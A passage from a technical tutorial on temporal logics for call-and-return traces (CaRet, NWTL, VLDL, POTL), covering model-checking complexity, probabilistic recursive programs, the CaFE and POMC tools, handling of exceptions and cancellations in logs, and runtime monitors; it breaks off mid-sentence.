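CaRet, NWTL, VLTL and VLDL describe one trace at a time, whereas VP-μ and BCARET are branching-time logics, which describe the tree of everything a program could do next. BCARET adds "on some run" and "on every run" to CaRet's operators. VP-μ defines properties by fixed points and can express how one call may return in different ways in different futures. These logics can express that whenever build takes the lock, it is still possible to release it before build returns. Suppose two programs each release the lock before returning in some runs but not in others. One chooses whether to release the lock after taking it, so it satisfies the requirement. The other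 chooses before taking the lock, so in some runs it takes a lock that it can no longer release before returning, which violates the requirement. Both programs can produce exactly the same traces, so no linear-time formula can distinguish them. For the same reason, checking such a requirement takes a model of the program, not just a log.

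## Model checking: what is decidable and at what cost

Model checking decides whether every run of a finite program model satisfies a formula. Unlike a log, which records one run, a recursive model can have infinitely many runs, with calls nested to any depth. In 2004, Alur and colleagues showed that model checking is still decidable for CaRet, and that its worst-case complexity is no higher than for LTL on the same models.

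### Recursive state machines

A recursive state machine (RSM) has finitely many modules, one for each procedure. Each module is a finite graph of nodes and boxes. Nodes are points in the procedure's execution. Some are entries, where the module can start, and some are exits, where it can finish. A box is a place where the module calls another module or itself. An edge into a box leads to a call, which selects one entry of the called module. The box has one return for each exit of the called module, and edges out of the box start at these returns. Nodes, calls and returns carry the labels that formulas refer to.

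If several edges leave the same point, a run may take any of them. This choice can represent anything the model leaves out, such as user input or a language model's next action.

The state of a run consists of its current position and a stack of the boxes it has entered but not yet left. A call pushes its box, and an exit pops the top box and continues at the matching return. The stack has no height limit, so a finite RSM can have infinitely many states.

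The following model has a single module, test, which can call itself. Boxes are in square brackets:

```
start ──► [first: test] ──► idle ──► idle ──► ...

enter ──► exit
enter ──► [again: test] ──► after ──► exit
```

A run begins at "start" and calls test through the box "first". Each invocation of test begins at its entry, "enter". It either finishes immediately or calls test again and finishes after that call returns. After the first call returns, the run stays at "idle" forever, because CaRet's original definition covers only infinite traces. If test calls itself once, the trace is "start, call test, enter, call test, enter, exit, return test, after, exit, return test, idle, idle, ...". All events except the calls and returns are internal.

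This trace satisfies "every call returns", □(call → ○ᵃ ret), and so does any run in which `test` calls itself a finite number of times. The model satisfies the formula only if every other run does too.

### Why the model and the requirement must share their calls

A requirement is context-free if some pushdown automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy it. No algorithm can check recursive models against arbitrary context-free requirements, as Bozzelli, Montanari and Peron (2019) recall in *Interval Temporal Logic for Visibly Pushdown Systems*. The standard proof records a Turing machine's computation as a sequence of configurations C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, with every second one written backwards. One pushdown automaton can check that C₂ follows from C₁ by pushing C₁ and popping it while reading C₂, then do the same for C₃ and C₄ and every later pair. Another can check the remaining steps,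 from C₂ to C₃, from C₄ to C₅ and so on.

The Turing machine halts exactly when some finite record ends in a halting configuration and passes both checks. If the model produces every finite record that ends in a halting configuration and passes the first check, and the requirement is that a record fails the second check, then every run of the model satisfies the requirement exactly when the Turing machine never halts. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine never halts, so this model-checking problem is undecidable.

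In this proof, one automaton pops while reading C₂ and the other pushes. This cannot happen with CaRet, because the automaton for a CaRet formula pushes at the model's calls and pops at its returns. The model and the formula's automaton can therefore share one stack, like two visibly pushdown automata (VPAs) with the same declaration.

Alur and colleagues show that a CaRet formula can describe the runs of an RSM, with one label for each vertex. Joining two such formulas with "and" does not reintroduce the undecidable problem, because the combined formula describes only runs in which both machines call and return at the same moments.

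VLDL, which has automata inside its temporal operators, depends on the same restriction. If its operators could contain any deterministic pushdown automaton, satisfiability, validity, model checking and games would all be undecidable. For satisfiability, Weinert and Zimmermann take two such automata, 𝒜₁ and 𝒜₂, and an event "end" that neither of them reads. The formula ⟨𝒜₁⟩end ∧ ⟨𝒜₂⟩end is satisfiable exactly when both automata accept some common trace, and it is undecidable whether they do.

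### The procedure for CaRet

The procedure searches for a run that satisfies the negation of the requirement. The negation of "every call returns" is ◇lost, where "lost" abbreviates call ∧ ¬○ᵃ ret. The negation holds if some call has no matching return.

We first list the formulas whose truth matters, called the closure. The closure of a formula contains the formula itself, its subformulas, call, ret and int, and the negations of all these. For every until formula, it also contains that formula with a "next" of the same kind in front. Since ◇lost abbreviates an until formula, its closure includes ○◇lost. The size of the closure is proportional to the length of the formula.

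An atom is a consistent choice of which formulas in the closure hold at one event. For each formula in the closure, it contains either the formula or its negation, but not both, and it contains exactly one of call, ret and int. It must also respect the meanings of "or" and "until", so ◇lost belongs to an atom exactly when lost or ○◇lost does. In our example, an atom is determined by the kind of event, whether ○ᵃ ret holds, and whether ○◇lost holds, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 atoms.

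The procedure then combines the model with the atoms. At each event of a run it guesses an atom that fits the event's labels, and the following rules eliminate wrong guesses:

1. The formula ○φ is in an atom exactly when φ is in the atom of the next event. The same applies to ○ᵃφ between two neighbouring events of one invocation. The last event before a return may not promise any ○ᵃφ.
2. A call pushes its atom together with its box. The matching return pops them, and ○ᵃφ must be in the call's atom exactly when φ is in the return's atom.
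3. Inside the called invocation, ○⁻φ holds exactly when φ is in the call's atom. After the return, the caller formulas are again those in the popped atom. In trace T, for example, ○⁻test holds at events 4 to 6, and ○⁻build holds again at event 7.
4. Each invocation gets a tag, "returns" or "never returns". An invocation tagged "never returns" cannot reach an exit. The call that started it may not promise any ○ᵃφ, and the invocation that made the call must have the same tag.

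To check an LTL formula, the stack only needs to hold the boxes. For a CaRet formula, it must also hold the requirements on returns that have not yet happened, because recursion can leave any number of these requirements open at once.

Under these rules alone, an invocation tagged "returns" might never return, or ◇lost might remain true at every event because ○◇lost does, without lost ever holding. Büchi conditions rule out both cases. The run must visit invocations tagged "never returns" infinitely often, counting the outermost level as one of them. For every until formula, the run must also have infinitely many events at which the formula is false or its second part holds. For the abstract until, only events in invocations tagged "never returns" count, so events inside a completed call can't count as progress for its caller. The caller until needs no such condition because the caller path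 is finite.

We can now apply the rules to test. If a call returns, the return's atom contains ret, so rule 2 puts ○ᵃ ret in the call's atom, and lost is false. Lost can hold only at a call that never returns. If the first call returned, every call inside it would return too, so for lost to hold anywhere, the first call must never return.

Its invocation begins at "enter" and cannot go to "exit", so it must call test again. If this second call returned, the run would reach "after", which leads only to "exit". The second call therefore never returns either, and the same argument applies to every later call. Only one run remains:

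```
1  start
2  call test
3    enter
4    call test
5      enter
6      call test
7        enter
         ...
```

None of its calls returns, so the model violates the formula.

### Searching with summary edges

The combined model's stack can grow without limit, so a computer cannot search all the model's states one by one. Alur and colleagues avoid this search by first working out what completed calls can do.

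For each module, the algorithm determines which exits a run can reach from which entries. In the model of test, "enter" leads directly to "exit", so a call of test can return. The algorithm records this by adding a summary edge across each box, from the call to its return. The edge across "again" creates another path from "enter" to "exit", through "after". In a larger model, such a path could lead to more summary edges, so the algorithm continues until it finds no more. It also records which Büchi conditions a run can meet during the call that each summary edge replaces.

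The algorithm then adds an edge from every call to the entry it leads to. A run that takes this edge enters a call that will never return, so the algorithm does not need to store its box. The result is a finite graph without a stack. A violating run exists exactly when a cycle that meets all the Büchi conditions is reachable from the start.

In the combined model for test, only entries tagged "returns" can reach an exit. Entries tagged "never returns" lie on the cycle "enter, call test, enter", where lost holds at every call. Following this cycle gives the violating run above.

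### What the bound means

For an RSM S and a CaRet formula φ, the procedure takes time

|S| · θ² · 2^O(|φ|).

Here |S| is the size of the model and |φ| is the length of the formula. Each module has a value, which is the smaller of its number of entries and its number of exits, and θ is the largest of these values. In the model of test, θ is 1. A module with three true-or-false arguments and one true-or-false result has eight entries and two exits, so its value is 2. The factor θ² arises because the algorithm has to relate entries to exits.

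If θ is fixed, the running time is linear in the size of the model. Since θ cannot exceed that size, the running time is at most cubic. But the model may be much larger than the program, because its nodes must distinguish the values of the program's variables. Twenty Boolean variables can require 2²⁰ (about a million) nodes for a single line of code.

The exponential factor comes from the atoms, whose number can double with each additional temporal operator. Many useful requirements have only a few operators, which limits this growth.

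Checking a CaRet formula against a recursive state machine (RSM) is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time, though many instances may be easy. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete even if we fix the RSM and vary only the formula. Checking LTL on RSMs is also EXPTIME-complete, so CaRet is more expressive than LTL with the same worst-case complexity on these models.

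The table compares the logics on infinite traces. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some trace satisfies a formula. A finite-state model has no stack, but its events may still include calls and returns.

| Logic | Satisfiability | Model checking, finite-state model | Model checking, recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| CaRet | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
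| NWTL | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| NWTL with within | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| VLDL | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

2EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time, 2 to the power of an exponential.

Removing the stack from the model lowers the complexity of model checking only for LTL. A finite-state machine with one state for each kind of event can produce every trace, so a formula holds on that machine exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. Checking this is as hard as checking satisfiability. If a finite-state model has no calls or returns, however, CaRet's abstract operators mean the same as LTL's, and its caller operators have no callers to refer to.

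The difference between PSPACE and EXPTIME may also matter less than it seems, because the usual method for checking LTL on a finite-state model already takes time exponential in the formula and linear in the model.

### NWTL, within and VLDL

Alur and colleagues check NWTL in much the same way as CaRet. They translate the formula φ into a nested word automaton of size 2^O(|φ|). At each call, the automaton puts its requirements for the matching return on the link between the two. A pending call has no matching return, so its link must carry no requirements.

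The main addition is a rule for summary paths. The formula φ U^σ↓ ψ holds at an event if ψ holds there, or if φ holds there and the whole formula holds again at a permitted later event. The permitted events are the next event, unless it is a return, and the matching return if the current event is a call. A general summary path first leaves invocations and then enters others, so the procedure splits the until operator for these paths into an upward part and a downward part.

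Model checking with the within operator takes more computation because the checker may have to evaluate the same formula separately for each open call, and so track a set of atoms instead of one. A formula with 2ⁿ atoms has 2^(2ⁿ) sets of atoms, which suggests the source of the second exponential. Adding only within to CaRet causes this increase.

Negation is the difficulty in VLDL. Complementing a nondeterministic VPA can make it exponentially larger, and repeating this for each nested operator would produce a tower of exponentials. Weinert and Zimmermann avoid this by first building an automaton that jumps from calls to returns and is easy to complement. Its size is at most quadratic in the length of the formula, and only the final translation into a VPA is exponential.

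A favourable complexity class does not guarantee a fast tool. In 2018, Weinert and Zimmermann knew of no efficient solver for the emptiness problem their method relies on. They pointed to an alternative translation that produces Büchi games, for which mature tools existed.

### Several futures and games

Model checking is also EXPTIME-complete for VP-μ, the fixed-point logic that can describe several possible futures of a call. Bozzelli and colleagues propose another branching-time logic, nested BHS, whose formulas describe whole stretches of a run instead of single events. A special label marks the stretches where all calls and returns match. Nested BHS includes CaRet and NWTL and can also refer to different histories that lead to the same state.

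Its model-checking problem is decidable but non-elementary, so no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. Bozzelli and colleagues conjecture that the non-elementary complexity comes only from nesting one operator, which resembles *within* and restricts a formula's evaluation to a given stretch.

Solving a game is a harder problem than model checking. In a game, the program makes some of the choices in the model and its environment makes the rest. The problem is to decide whether the program can make its choices so that the requirement holds whatever the environment does. For example, a program may control when it releases a lock but not whether a test fails.

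Weinert and Zimmermann prove that solving such games with VLDL requirements is 3EXPTIME-complete. Translating the formula into a VPA adds one exponential, and solving the game with that VPA adds two more. The running time is also exponential in the size of the model, whereas model checking is only polynomial in it. Games on pushdown systems are equally hard with LTL requirements, but those on finite graphs take only doubly exponential time.

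Even if the program can win the game, it may need infinite memory to do so. No finite-state controller can then carry out a winning strategy, so solving the game does not always produce a deployable program.

### Recursive programs with random choices

A model fails the check if even one run violates the formula, however unlikely that run is. Suppose the procedure test calls itself with probability ½ and otherwise finishes. The run in which test calls itself forever has probability ½ · ½ · ½ · ... = 0. Because of that run, the model still violates "every call returns", even though the formula holds with probability 1.

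Winkler and colleagues show how to decide whether a random recursive program satisfies a CaRet formula with probability 1, or with at least a given probability. Their question about chains of infection in an epidemic is one example. They model the program as a pushdown automaton with probabilities on its transitions, and require that the transitions from any one state all push, all pop, or all leave the stack unchanged. Programs that make random choices only in internal statements, such as assigning a random value to a variable, meet this condition.

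Their method has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi VPA, which can be exponentially larger.
2. Turn this into a deterministic VPA with a stair-parity condition, which can add another exponential. Determinism ensures that each run of the program corresponds to exactly one run of the automaton.
3. Combine the automaton with the program, using a single stack.
4. Build a finite Markov chain, a system whose next state depends at random on its current one. It visits only the positions that the stair-parity condition looks at, skipping completed calls.

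On this chain, the stair-parity condition becomes an ordinary parity condition. To find the chain's probabilities, we need to know how likely calls are to return. Suppose test finishes immediately with probability ¼ and otherwise calls itself three times in a row before finishing. The probability x that a call returns satisfies

x = ¼ + ¾x³.

The correct value is the smallest non-negative solution, (√21 − 3)/6, or about 0.26. A call can complete only if every call inside it returns, so this is also the probability that every call returns.

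In other programs, the probability may be a number that cannot be written using integers, arithmetic and roots. The method therefore describes the probability with polynomial equations and inequalities instead of calculating it exactly. An algorithm can then decide whether any real numbers satisfy them.

Winkler and colleagues obtain these results:

| Requirement given as | Is the probability 1? | Is it at least a given value? |
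|---|---|---|
| deterministic stair-parity VPA | in PSPACE | in PSPACE |
| nondeterministic Büchi VPA | EXPTIME-complete | in EXPSPACE |
| CaRet formula | in 2EXPTIME | in 2EXPSPACE |

EXPSPACE and 2EXPSPACE allow exponential and doubly exponential memory. Entries with "in" are upper bounds, so those problems may be easier. The two exponentials between the first and last rows come from the first two steps of the method.

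### CaFE: checking C programs

Frama-C is a platform for analysing C programs, and Frama-C's *CaFE* is a small model checker that adds CaRet to it. CaFE is a separate open-source plug-in. The user supplies a C file and a second file with the formula. (Another model checker, POMC, uses a related logic in which one event can end several calls.)

A C program can have far too many states to list, so CaFE uses Eva, another Frama-C plug-in, to compute an over-approximation, which includes every state the program can reach and possibly some it cannot. If the model that CaFE checks likewise includes every real run and possibly others, then a formula that holds on all runs of the model also holds for the program. A violation in the model may be a false alarm, because the program may be unable to perform that run.

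This C function shows how a false alarm can arise:

```
void test(int n) { if (n > 0) test(n - 1); }
```

If we call test with n = 10, it calls itself ten times and returns from every call. Suppose an analysis records only that n is between 0 and 10 whenever test starts. The resulting model omits the fact that n decreases with each call, so it allows another call at every depth. It therefore has the same endless run as the RSM above, and "every call returns" fails on the model although the program satisfies it. This run would not violate a partial-correctness requirement for test, because such a requirement applies only to calls that return.

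## Calls ended by an error or a cancellation

An exception, a timeout or a cancelled task can end several open calls at once. Suppose a user stops a build job while it is waiting for a test, which is itself waiting for a fetch:

```
1  call build
2    call test
3      call fetch
4  cancel
```

Event 4 ends all three invocations, but a nested word cannot link it to all three calls, because a return can match at most one call. If we declare "cancel" a return, it matches "call fetch", and the calls to build and test stay pending. If we declare it an internal event, all three calls stay pending. In both cases, later events appear to happen inside a task that has already ended.

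This can make a checker accept a dangerous action. Suppose the user approved the build, and a rule allows deletions only if an approved task is among the callers: □((call ∧ delete) → ◇⁻approved). If the agent deletes a file after the build is cancelled, "call build" is still on the caller path, so the rule allows the deletion.

### A table of precedence

Operator precedence languages allow one event to end several calls. Floyd introduced them in 1963 for parsing. In "a + b × c", a parser has to group b × c first, and a table that compares the operators is enough to tell it so without brackets. Chiari and colleagues use such a table for traces with four kinds of event. Besides calls and returns, there are handlers, which mark the point where a program starts to catch exceptions, and the exceptions themselves:

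| | call | return | handler | exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **call** | ⋖ | ≐ | ⋖ | ⋗ |
| **return** | ⋗ | ⋗ | ⋗ | ⋗ |
| **handler** | ⋖ | ⋗ | ⋖ | ≐ |
| **exception** | ⋗ | ⋗ | ⋗ | ⋗ |

An automaton with a stack reads the trace. At each step it compares the event on top of its stack (the row) with the next event of the trace (the column):

- ⋖ means that the next event is nested inside the top one. The automaton pushes it.
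- ≐ means that the two events belong together, like a call and its return. The next event replaces the top one.
- ⋗ means that the top event is finished. The automaton pops it and compares the same next event with the new top.

If the stack is empty, the automaton pushes the next event, and at the end of the trace it pops whatever is left. A VPA has to read one event for every pop, but this automaton pops without reading any, so it can pop any number of calls before it moves past an exception.

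Chiari, Mandrioli and Pradella, in *Model-Checking Structured Context-Free Languages*, parse the trace "call, handler, call, call, exception, call, return, return". With task names added, the stack develops like this, with its top on the right:

| Event | Moves | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 call build | push | build |
| 2 handler | push | build, handler |
| 3 call test | push | build, handler, test |
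| 4 call fetch | push | build, handler, test, fetch |
| 5 exception | pop fetch, pop test, replace handler | build, exception |
| 6 call cleanup | pop exception, push | build, cleanup |
| 7 return cleanup | replace cleanup | build, return cleanup |
| 8 return build | pop return cleanup, replace build | return build |
| end | pop return build | empty |

At event 5, the table has "call ⋗ exception", so fetch and test both leave the stack. The next relation is "handler ≐ exception", which stops the popping and leaves build on the stack. Build then calls a cleanup task and returns normally.

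If we treat the cancellation in the first trace as an exception, no handler catches it, and it pops all three calls. A later deletion then has no callers, and the approval rule forbids it.

An exception stops at the nearest handler, but a cancellation may need to go past it. If `test` has installed a handler for failed downloads, a user who cancels the whole build does not want `test` to catch the cancellation and carry on. We can add two kinds of event, "scope" and "cancel", with "handler ⋗ cancel" and "scope ≐ cancel". A cancellation then pops both calls and handlers until it reaches its scope.

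*SMT-based Symbolic Model-Checking for Operator Precedence Languages* (Chiari, Geatti and colleagues, 2024) explains that any declaration of calls, returns and internal events can also be turned into a precedence table. The entry is ⋖ for a call followed by another call or an internal event, ≐ for a call followed by a return, and ⋗ for every other pair. Operator precedence languages therefore include all visibly pushdown languages. Languages that share a fixed table are closed under union, intersection and complement, and inclusion between them is decidable.

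### Links that share an end

The parse also produces links between events. After each pop, the automaton links the event now on top of the stack to the event it is about to read. The example has four links:

| Link | Relation | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | call ⋗ exception | the exception ended test |
| 2 to 5 | handler ≐ exception | the handler caught the exception |
| 1 to 6 | call ⋖ call | build called cleanup |
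| 1 to 8 | call ≐ return | build returned |

Two links start at event 1 and two end at event 5, whereas each event in a nested word has at most one link. Links never cross in either structure. Neighbouring events have no link, so only the relation between events 4 and 5, "call ⋗ exception", shows that fetch ended.

An earlier extension, coloured nested words, lets a return of a different colour close several calls. Several links can end at the same event, but no more than one can start there. In *POTL*, Chiari, Mandrioli and Pradella (2019) describe this extension as a partial attempt. They also mention context switches in real-time operating systems as another case where one event ends or restarts several procedures.

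### POTL

Precedence-oriented temporal logic (POTL) uses the relations in the table as directions. A step with ⋖ goes down into a nested task, a step with ⋗ goes up and out of one, and a step with ≐ stays at the same level. Its basic operators are:

- ○ᵘφ holds if φ holds at the next event and the step there goes up or stays level.
- χᵘφ holds if some link leads from the current event to a later one where φ holds, again going up or staying level.
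- ○ᵈφ and χᵈφ are the same for steps that go down or stay level.

The upward summary until repeats the two upward moves, and the downward summary until repeats the two downward moves. The downward form of "true until φ", written ◇ᵈφ, means that φ holds at the current event or at one nested inside it. At event 2 of the example, this covers events 2 to 5, which the handler protects. Each operator has a backward counterpart.

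Let thrown(φ) abbreviate ○ᵘ(exception ∧ φ) ∨ χᵘ(exception ∧ φ). At a call, it means that an exception ends the invocation and φ holds at that exception. The first part covers an exception immediately after the call, since neighbouring events have no link, and the second covers a later exception linked to the call. In the example, thrown(true) holds at event 4 by the first part and at event 3 by the second, but not at event 1.

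The requirement that no exception ever ends fetch is then

□((call ∧ fetch) → ¬thrown(true)).

The example violates it at event 4. A fetch that never ends would satisfy it.

A second requirement concerns what an exception leaves behind. If nobody holds the lock when a task starts, and an exception ends the task, the lock must be free again:

□((call ∧ free ∧ thrown(true)) → thrown(free)).

If the lock is free at event 3 but held after event 5, the formula is false, because the exception ended the call to test without releasing the lock. C++ programmers call requirements of this form exception safety.

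POTL also has hierarchical operators, which move between events that are linked to the same event. They can move from one call to the next call by the same invocation, or between calls that the same exception ended. If build called a report task after cleanup, one hierarchical step would lead from "call cleanup" to "call report". Chiari and colleagues use such an operator to require that, when a procedure A starts, the procedures on the stack, except possibly A's direct caller, have already called a procedure B.

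### Expressive power and cost

POTL is first-order complete on both finite and infinite traces, with first-order formulas that may use the order of events, their labels and the links from the parse. Satisfiability and model checking are EXPTIME-complete, as they are for NWTL, so the additional links do not raise the worst-case complexity class.

Its predecessor, OPTL, is not first-order complete. *Temporal Logic and Model Checking for Operator Precedence Languages* (Chiari, Mandrioli and Pradella, 2018) introduced OPTL as the first temporal logic for these languages. OPTL can express more than NWTL, but it has no formula equivalent to ◇ᵈφ, which at a handler means that φ holds somewhere between the handler and the exception it catches. OPTL's summary until cannot jump from a call to a later call inside it. To get past a completed call, it must therefore be able to move upwards, but then it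 can also continue past the exception.

Each OPTL formula can prevent this only up to some fixed depth of nesting. If handler-exception pairs nest h levels deep inside the stretch, the formula needs until or since operators nested at least 2h + 1 deep.

### Experiments with POMC

POMC is a model checker for POTL. Chiari and colleagues tested it on a laptop with 15 GiB of memory. The memory column below shows what model checking itself used and leaves out the roughly 70 MiB that the program's runtime system reserves:

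| Model | States | Requirement | Holds? | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sample program | 12 | an exception ends B whenever A is on the stack | yes | 0.87 s | 10 MiB |
| medium version | 24 | same | no | 0.67 s | 4 MiB |
| larger version | 30 | same | yes | 1.01 s | 14 MiB |
| bank account | 42 | nobody reads the balance while a procedure without payment permission is on the stack | yes | 0.31 s | 3 MiB |
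| C++ stack, unsafe | 63 | no exception ends push or pop after a change to the stack | no | 1.49 s | 42 MiB |
| C++ stack, safe | 77 | same | yes | 0.64 s | 7 MiB |
| C++ stack, unsafe | 63 | exceptions from the stack's elements reach the caller | yes | 5.29 s | 164 MiB |
| C++ stack, safe | 77 | same | yes | 0.84 s | 16 MiB |

The unsafe C++ stack is a data structure from a programming tutorial. Its pop operation removes the top element before copying it for the caller, so the element is lost if copying throws an exception. POMC found a counterexample.

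The researchers also checked 34 formulas on the larger version of the sample program. POMC finished 33 of them in under 8 seconds each, and 31 of those in under a second. Checking the remaining formula, which used a hierarchical operator, exhausted the laptop's memory. On a machine with 512 GiB of memory, it took 367 seconds and used 16.3 GiB.

The researchers wrote these small models directly as automata, and the prototype handled only finite traces. The results show that a variety of POTL formulas can be checked quickly, but they give little evidence about large programs. In later tests, POMC had trouble with longer arrays and variables of realistic size because it lists states one by one. Chiari and colleagues therefore turned the search for a violation into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying logical and arithmetic conditions. They report that in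 several cases this avoided the exponential growth in POMC's running time. Their method covers only POTL's future operators on finite traces.

### Writing a return for every call that ended

A harness that writes its own log has a cheaper option. When a cancellation ends several calls, it can write a return for each of them, innermost first, with the label "aborted":

```
1  call build
2    call test
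3      call fetch
4        cancel
5      return fetch     aborted
6    return test        aborted
7  return build         aborted
```

Now "cancel" can be an internal event, and every call has one return. VPAs and CaRet work again, with at most one extra event per call. The harness needs only a list of open calls, and a later deletion no longer appears to happen inside the build call.

Both POTL requirements become CaRet formulas. "No error or cancellation ends fetch" is □((call ∧ fetch) → ¬○ᵃ aborted), and the rule about the lock is

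□((call ∧ free ∧ ○ᵃ aborted) → ○ᵃ free).

The separate returns can also record more than a single exception can. If test releases its lock while shutting down, the harness can log the unlock between events 5 and 6, where it belongs to test. An unlock logged after a single exception event would not belong to test, because test would no longer be on the stack.

The same idea works for model checking if each module of a recursive state machine has a second exit for errors. When a call leaves through this exit, the calling module either handles the error or goes to its own error exit. For existing logs that record exceptions and handlers, a small program can run the parse above and insert an aborted return for every call that an exception pops. POTL is still convenient when many requirements concern exceptions, since its formulas can refer to them directly.

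The harness must not use aborted returns to tidy up after every fault. In trace V, build returns while test is still open. If the harness responded by inserting "return test, aborted" before "return build", the trace would satisfy matched closing and the fault would disappear. A second rule prevents this:

□(○aborted → (cancel ∨ aborted)).

It allows an aborted return only directly after a cancellation or another aborted return. To cover errors, timeouts and any cleanup events between the returns, the formula must list them alongside "cancel". Whoever writes the requirement must also decide whether an aborted subtask counts as closed. If it does not, matched closing becomes □((call ∧ x) → ○ᵃ(x ∧ ¬aborted)) for each task name x.

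Timeouts are harder because a timeout shows only that the harness has stopped waiting. A remote fetch may still be running and may write a file after the log records its end. The harness should write "aborted" only after confirming that the task has stopped. If it cannot confirm this, it should use a different label, such as "abandoned". It should log any result that arrives later as an internal event with its own label, since a second return for fetch would close some other call.

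The method fails if the logging process crashes, because nothing is left to write the returns. The log then ends with open calls, like the log of a run still in progress. After a restart, the harness can work out from the log which calls were open and append the missing returns, but it cannot recover events that happened after the last entry. For example, fetch may have returned normally, and test may then have deleted a file. The harness should therefore label the returns it appends "unknown", and a checker should give no verdict on requirements that depend on how the calls ended or on what happened between the last entry and the restart. With operator precedence, the restarted harness could write a single "restart" event that closes every open call, without working out which calls were open, but the lost events would still be missing.

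## Checking a trace while it is produced

A monitor reads a trace event by event during the run. It needs no model of the program, so it can check an agent whose next action nobody can predict. However, it checks only the current run, and at any point it has read only the beginning of that run.

### From a formula to a monitor

The standard method translates the formula into a VPA and makes it deterministic. The resulting monitor reads each event once. It stores its current state and one stack symbol for each open call, so its memory grows with the nesting depth rather than the length of the run. A run of a million events that never nests deeper than eight calls needs at most eight stack entries.

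The deterministic VPA can be exponentially larger than the original, but the monitor doesn't have to build it in full. It can store the current set of pairs and compute the next set when an event arrives. If the original VPA has n states, a set takes up to n² bits, each open call adds another n² bits and the call's label, and an update takes time polynomial in n. For a CaRet formula, n can itself be exponential in the formula's length. A precomputed transition table is faster if it fits into memory.

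Some requirements cannot be checked without memory that grows with call depth. For example, a checker for "if p holds when a procedure starts, q holds when it returns" must store at least one bit for each open call.

### A monitor for closing in scope

The following program checks closing in scope, compares the names of calls and returns, and stops at its first report. As in the earlier automaton, the value is "own" if the current invocation has something open, "outer" if only its callers do, and "none" if nothing is open.

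```
start:      value = none, stack empty

call x:     push (x, value)
            if value = own, set value = outer

lock:       set value = own
unlock:     set value = none

return x:   if the stack is empty, report "no open call"
            pop (y, saved)
            if x ≠ y, report "wrong task returned"
            if value = own, report "left something open"
            if value = outer, set value = saved
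```

Here is the program on traces T and V, with the top of the stack on the right:

| Trace | Event | Value afterwards | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 call build | none | (build, none) |
| T | 2 lock | own | (build, none) |
| T | 3 call test | outer | (build, none) (test, own) |
| T | 4 call fetch | outer | (build, none) (test, own) (fetch, outer) |
| T | 5 return fetch | outer | (build, none) (test, own) |
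| T | 6 unlock | none | (build, none) (test, own) |
| T | 7 return test | none | (build, none) |
| T | 8 return build | none | empty |
| V | 1 call build | none | (build, none) |
| V | 2 call test | none | (build, none) (test, none) |
| V | 3 return build | | report: wrong task returned |

The entry (test, own) records that build had an unclosed lock when it called test. If test never unlocked, "return test" would set the value back to "own", and the monitor would report build when build returns. In T, test does unlock, so the entry has no effect. Trace V contains no lock, so only the comparison of names detects its fault.

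The monitor does at most one push or pop and a few comparisons per event, regardless of the run's length or nesting depth. For each open call, it stores one name and one of three values.

Checking closing in scope on its own takes even less memory. The monitor stores only the current depth and the depth of the latest lock, and it deletes the lock depth at every unlock. A return from the stored lock depth is a violation. Storing only the latest lock's depth is enough because any earlier lock that is still open belongs to the same invocation or one further out; otherwise the monitor would already have stopped. For local closing, a monitor has to store whether each open call has a lock of its own to release.

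### Verdicts on an unfinished run

At each event, a requirement has one of three verdicts:

- false, if no continuation of the trace can satisfy the requirement;
- true, if every continuation satisfies it;
- not yet known, if some continuations satisfy it and others do not.

*Impartiality and Anticipation for Monitoring of Visibly Context-free Properties* (Decker, Leucker and Thoma, 2013) defines the verdicts this way for infinite continuations. A monitor gives the earliest correct verdict if it reports "true" or "false" at the first event where the definition allows it.

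The property "closing in scope" becomes false when an invocation returns with something still open, because no later unlock can change that. Until then the verdict is "not yet known", since build may still unlock. The property never becomes true while the trace is running, because a later invocation could take the lock and return without releasing it.

By contrast, a monitor for "every call returns" would run forever without reaching a verdict. The verdict is never false, because all the open calls may still return, and never true, because the next call might hang. A requirement is monitorable if, after any beginning of a trace, some continuation leads to a definite verdict, so this one is not monitorable.

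| Requirement | First event with verdict "false" | First event with verdict "true" |
|---|---|---|
| matched closing, calls may stay open | a return with the wrong name | never |
| closing in scope | the return of an invocation that left something open | never |
| fetch runs only within build | a call of fetch outside build | never |
| test runs at least once | never | the first call of test |
| every call returns | never | never |

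Two changes make the last requirement checkable. The monitor can require that no call is open when the harness writes "end", and it can set a deadline for each call, such as ten minutes. But a monitor acts only when an event arrives, and a task that hangs may produce none, so the harness has to write a timeout event itself.

A monitor that receives only events can detect only some violations of the CaRet formula for local closing, □(lock → ◇ᵃ unlock). If an invocation locks and then returns without unlocking, the monitor can report the violation at the return. An invocation that locks and then runs forever without unlocking also violates the formula, but the monitor can never report it.

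### Monitors for past-time CaRet

A formula about the past is true or false at every event, so a monitor can report whether it holds now. Roşu, Chen and Ball (2008), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, use this to monitor a past-time version of CaRet. The temporal operators in this version are "previously" and "since" (S), each in an ordinary and an abstract form. "φ S ψ" holds if ψ held at some event up to now and φ has held at every event after it. The abstract form of "since", written Sᵃ here, skips the inside of completed calls. Unlike CaRet's abstract path, it can continue backwards from an invocation into its caller.

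The logic also distinguishes a call from the beginning of the called procedure, and the procedure's end from the return. The caller's data may be available only at the call, and the procedure's own data only once the procedure has begun. In trace T, we can place a "begin" directly after each call and an "end" directly before each return.

The generated monitor keeps one bit for each temporal operator and updates it at every event:

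1. If a procedure begins, push the bits of all abstract operators.
2. Update each "since", inner ones first. The new value of φ S ψ is ψ ∨ (φ ∧ old value).
3. Output whether the whole formula holds.
4. Update each "previously", outer ones first, so that an outer operator can still read the old value of an inner one.
5. If a procedure ends, pop the saved bits.

This method avoids the exponential growth because it never constructs an automaton. The work for each event is proportional to the length of the formula. It stores one bit for each ordinary operator, plus one bit for each abstract operator at every level of nesting.

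One example from the paper is that a procedure must release what it acquired before it ends. For locks, this is local closing:

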